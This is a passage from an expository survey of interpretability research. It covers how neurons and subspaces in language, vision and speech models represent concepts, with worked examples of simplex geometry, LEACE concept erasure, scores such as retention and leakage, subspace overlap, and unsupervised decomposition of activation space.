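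How modular a neuron looks still depends on the list of factors. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that helps Llama produce the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of John's Gospel. The neuron looks modular if the factor is the next word, but not if the factors are computer security and the Bible.

The findings don't settle whether the representations are compact, because the share of neurons that represent only one thing doesn't measure how many neurons represent the same thing. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. The same pattern occurs in a one-hot block or a tiled circle, where each unit represents only one factor but no unit is enough to represent that factor alone.

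A single neuron cannot write a circular concept, such as the days of the week, as a circle. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that a neuron adds its activity times one fixed vector, so it can move the activation only back and forth along a line. Writing a circle takes at least two neurons, even if both can take negative values. Seven neurons, one for each day, would also work.

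The number of neurons that represent an object's identity seems to depend on the size of the network. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. The larger networks can distinguish more cars, but a metric that rewards encoding each factor in one coordinate would score the smaller ones higher.

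Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Hindustan Times quotes as a sceptic, has a related worry about safety. A neuron may make sense by itself but contribute to something quite different when it is active together with another, so a complete list of what single neurons do might not fully explain the model.

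## Categories and concepts scored as whole subspaces in language models

Most categories in language have no order, unlike the days of the week, which follow one another in a loop. An animal can be a mammal, a bird or a fish, for example. Such a category is the language model's version of object identity. It needs more than one dimension because a single line would put one of the classes between the others, whereas a circle needs more than one because its values loop.

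### Corners of a simplex

Park, Choe and colleagues study the last step of a language model in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). The model has an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation.

Suppose the output vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" were evenly spaced along a line. The products $\lambda\cdot\gamma$ would be evenly spaced too, so a model that gave "mammal" and "fish" equal probability would have to give "bird" the same probability, even when the context ruled out a bird. If the three vectors form a triangle instead, the model can give the three words any relative probabilities.

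A simplex is a shape with $k$ corners that spans $k-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle. For a value such as bird, Park and colleagues look for a vector that, when added to $\lambda$, makes bird words more likely without changing their relative probabilities or affecting unrelated concepts. They prove that if the model can produce every distribution over $k$ mutually exclusive values, their $k$ vectors are the corners of a simplex.

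No single direction then represents the category. The direction from mammal to bird contrasts only those two values, while "kind of animal" spans the whole plane of the triangle. The one-hot code for 100 objects forms the same kind of shape, with one corner on each axis.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small model from 2024 whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then projected the held-out members and random words onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored near 1 and the random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0.

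The simplex is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any $k$ points form one in a space with at least $k-1$ dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, shows simplices for categories made of random objects, and for animals in an untrained model. It raises the same objection to the theory's prediction that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", since random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.02.

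Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to new ones. Shuffled words also gave right angles at first, because every word in the smaller category was also in the larger one. When the researchers drew a separate 70% sample for each category, the cosines for shuffled words moved to around −0.2, while those for unshuffled words stayed near 0. This difference answers the objection about right angles. On the simplex, Park adds only that words should cluster at the corners and in practice scatter slightly around them. The test on held-out words is better evidence, since shuffled vectors fail it.

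Later work gives the idea mixed support. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds that the Germanic languages form a simplex-like shape in Qwen3-4B, roughly perpendicular to the direction for the Germanic family. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) traces the idea to neural collapse, the tendency of image classifiers to place classes at the corners of a simplex in the final layer. Other researchers have extended neural collapse to next-token prediction.

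*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate many-valued concepts, includes random nouns as a control. Unrelated words should need more dimensions than a real concept, and they do in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. But in the larger Gemma-3-27B, some real concepts score below the random nouns. Either those concepts have a shape that the benchmark doesn't cover, or the methods fail to find it.

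### Four scores for one subspace

If a concept occupies a subspace, an evaluator can ask what that subspace contains and what remains outside it. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater do this in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026). They split the activation space into a concept's subspace and the remainder, then train simple classifiers on each part:

- **Retention** is the accuracy of predicting the concept from its subspace.
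- **Leakage** is the accuracy of predicting the concept from the remainder.
- **Purity** is the error rate for a second concept predicted from the first one's subspace.
- **Interference** is the error rate for the second concept predicted from the remainder.

Higher retention and purity are better, as are lower leakage and interference. None of the scores refers to coordinates or penalises a concept for needing several dimensions. For the perfect code for 100 objects at 64 orientations, with the circle's plane as the orientation subspace, retention is 100%, leakage is 1.6% (chance level, 1 in 64), purity is 99% and interference is 0. These are the best possible values, and rotating the whole code doesn't change them.

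The evaluator still has to find the subspace. The best of the five methods that Naowarat and colleagues compare is LEACE, a published technique for erasing a concept. It computes the covariance $\Sigma$ between the activations and the one-hot labels, and a matrix $W$ that whitens the activations, meaning that it gives them equal variance in every direction. With $U$ for the left singular vectors of $W\Sigma$, the projection onto the concept's subspace is

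$$P = W^{-1}UU^{\top}W,$$

and multiplying an activation by $I-P$ erases the concept. Afterwards all the concept's values have the same average activation, so on the data used to compute $P$, a trained linear classifier can do no better than always guess the most common value.

They first applied this to short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions, encoded by BERT, a text model from 2018. The full activation predicted gender with 99.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the majority gender. A subspace taken from the weights of an ordinary linear classifier had a retention of 99.3% but a leakage of 98.7%, so gender was almost as predictable after the subspace was removed. LEACE's subspace had the same retention and a leakage of 58.6%. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, and a subspace that predicts a concept well may not be the only one that does. Conclusions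 about the shape of a concept may therefore hold for one such subspace but not for another.

The purity of LEACE's profession subspace was 26.6%, well short of the 46.5% that would mean it held no information about gender. Part of this shortfall may be unavoidable, because knowing that someone works in a mostly female profession is evidence of their gender, however cleanly the model separates profession and gender.

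### Large subspaces and nonlinear readers

Retention alone is easy to maximise, because the whole activation space retains everything. Naowarat and colleagues show what happens as a subspace grows towards the whole space. They used HuBERT, a speech model from 2021 with 768-dimensional activations, and estimated a subspace for the speaker's identity from 1,172 voices. They tested it on 40 other voices, with phones (speech sounds) as the second concept. All results are percentages.

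| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 768 (whole space) | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |
| Best possible | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

Retention and leakage improve all the way down the table, so judging by them alone would favor using the whole space. Purity reveals the problem with large subspaces much earlier in the table than interference does. At 500 dimensions, the speaker subspace predicts phones with about 70% accuracy, but erasing it hardly harms phone recognition because the rest of the space also holds much of the same information.

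Limiting the size of the subspace also helps, but not always. In a BERT model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict professions, 28 random directions retained 84.1% accuracy on profession, the same as the full activation. Their leakage was 84.2%, so they did not isolate profession. An evaluator therefore needs to check retention against leakage or a random subspace of the same size, even when the subspace is small.

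A category can have high retention without forming a simplex. A linear classifier gives every value a score and picks the highest. If a single axis stores an object's serial number $x$, the score $2kx-k^2$ for object $k$ is highest when $k = x$, so one dimension retains all 100 identities. The simplex comes from being able to adjust each value's probability separately, which is a stronger requirement than being able to identify the value.

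Linear erasure has a different blind spot. Consider a mug seen from the front, the back and the two sides, with a code that holds the cosine and sine of its angle:

| View | Code | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Front | (1, 0) | End-on |
| Side | (0, 1) | Side-on |
| Back | (−1, 0) | End-on |
| Other side | (0, −1) | Side-on |

Both labels have the same average code, (0, 0), so their covariance with the code is zero and LEACE erases nothing. A logistic regression can do no better than guessing, so linear leakage stays at 50%. But a classifier that squares the cosine gets 1 for every end-on view and 0 for every side-on view, and recovers the label perfectly. Naowarat and colleagues used only linear classifiers and list this as a limitation, though the four definitions would work with nonlinear ones. Low linear leakage is not enough when erasure is meant to hide something, such as gender from a hiring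 tool.

LEACE's guarantee against leakage also fails on new data. When it was fitted on only 40 voices, a classifier could still identify new speakers from the remainder with 54.4% accuracy. Phones, a fixed set of 39 speech sounds, were much easier to isolate. A phone subspace retained 82.6% accuracy of a possible 87.8%, with 94.3% purity, although its leakage was still 29.6%. Object identity resembles speaker identity in that there are always new objects.

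### Two planes that share a direction

These four scores depend on classifiers and their training data. If an evaluator already has a subspace for each concept, geometry alone can show how far they coincide. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues use such a measure in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). For subspaces $A$ and $B$ with perpendicular projections $P_A$ and $P_B$,

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(P_A P_B)}{d_{\min}},$$

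where $d_{\min}$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if the larger contains the smaller.

In three dimensions, let a category with three values occupy the plane of the first two axes and an orientation occupy the plane of the last two. Then

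$$P_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P_B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_AP_B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is 1 and both planes have two dimensions, so the overlap is 0.5. The subspace-angle score of Pfau and colleagues would be 90 degrees here, so it would not reflect the shared direction.

The shared direction raises interference from 0 to 48%. Erasing the category's plane also removes one of the orientation's two coordinates, and a classifier using only the remaining one, such as the sine, gets only about half of the 64 orientations right.

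Two planes in four dimensions can have an overlap of 0.5 because they share one direction and are orthogonal in the other, or because both principal angles are 45 degrees ($\cos^2 45° = 0.5$). Reporting the separate angles would distinguish the two cases. Overlap also depends on the subspaces' dimensions, as retention does. In a space of $D$ dimensions, two random subspaces have an expected overlap of $d_{\max}/D$, where $d_{\max}$ is the dimension of the larger one. A subspace with $D/2$ dimensions therefore has an expected overlap of 0.5 with a random concept subspace that is no larger.

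Shai and colleagues applied the measure to small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, trained on artificial sequences. At each step, five hidden processes each emitted a symbol, and each combination of symbols was one of 432 tokens. The network received only the token, with no indication that it had five parts. To predict each process, the network needed to track two numbers. For three of the processes, these numbers gave a position in a triangle whose corners were the hidden states, and a point inside the triangle represented uncertainty about the state.

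Tracking the processes separately takes $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions, while tracking every combination of states jointly takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$. In a network with 120-dimensional activations, 11 dimensions came to hold 95% of the variance, whereas joint tracking would have needed 135.

The researchers found each process's subspace by varying that process while holding the others fixed, then applying PCA to the activations. The planes spanned by each process's first two components overlapped substantially in the untrained network. This overlap fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes, so training must have separated the planes. Near-zero overlap in the trained network would be weak evidence on its own, since random planes in 120 dimensions have an average overlap of 0.017.

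They also found that the five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 together, which they take as a sign of approximate orthogonality. This doesn't necessarily follow, and the measured overlaps are better evidence, because subspaces can meet only at the origin without being perpendicular. For example, two lines 10 degrees apart span two dimensions, so their dimensions add up exactly, yet their overlap is 0.97.

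These networks also seem to start with separate subspaces, even when that harms prediction. In further runs, the researchers sometimes replaced the true token with a random one, which made the ideal beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and used more only later.

### Finding subspaces without labels

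An evaluator of a real language model seldom has a list of its factors. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* divides the space using activations alone. It learns a rotation $R$, cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, and makes each activation's nearest neighbour within each block as close as possible. With $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ for block $s$ of the rotated activation $Rh_n$, the objective is

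$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{m\neq n}\operatorname{dist}\left(\hat h_n^{(s)}, \hat h_m^{(s)}\right).$$

The reasoning is that a block containing one category has few possible positions, so every point has close neighbours. A block that mixes parts of two categories allows many more combinations, so its points spread out. Small neighbour distances roughly indicate low entropy. A rotation can't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the individual blocks makes them less dependent on each other.

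The method starts with many small blocks of equal size and merges any pair whose mutual information, divided by their total number of dimensions, exceeds a threshold.

The test with known groups used a small network that compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group, like two categories with 20 values each. The network represented the groups in perpendicular subspaces. The method recovered this division almost perfectly, as two blocks of six dimensions, and came close to the true division in every other arrangement tested.

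Each group in this network occupied only five dimensions, however, so its 20 values did not form a simplex, which would need 19. Because the values never occur together, the network could pack them closely and lose only about 6% of the variance. A real model must do something similar for large categories, such as the previous token, which has far more possible values than the activation has dimensions. A score that required $k-1$ dimensions for every category would penalize this efficient packing.

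The method should also suit circular factors. In a circle's own plane, the points lie on a curve and have close neighbours, while in a plane that mixes two circles, they fill a disc. The method could therefore separate two evenly sampled circles, which GEOMANCER cannot do, as long as the circles lie in perpendicular planes.

For real activations, the paper uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, because earlier studies had established where it keeps certain information, such as the previous token or the subject of a sentence. The researchers replaced one block's contents with those from another sentence and measured the effect on the output. They used the Gini coefficient to summarise how unequal the blocks' effects were. It is 0 if all the blocks matter equally and approaches 1 if one block has all the effect. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

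The method averaged 0.71 across five kinds of information and three ways of adjusting for block size, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative, which groups the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Without any adjustment for size, the alternative scored higher on two of the five, including the subject's name, where it scored 0.74 and the method scored 0.50. The published figures use the settings that scored best on these same tests, so they probably overstate the method's performance.

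In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method separated two sources of an answer, the model's learned knowledge and the prompt. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about which prize he won. The model repeated the false statement about 60% of the time. Replacing the contents of one 256-dimensional block with those from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100%, which suggests that the block carried what the model had learned about Planck. A 64-dimensional block affected only copying from the prompt.

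These blocks are still coarse. For language models, the method started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions and could only merge them, so it could not isolate the plane that represents the weekdays or the triangle that represents a three-valued category. Each would share its block with about 30 other dimensions, so an evaluator would have to check whether the block encodes anything else before treating it as one concept.
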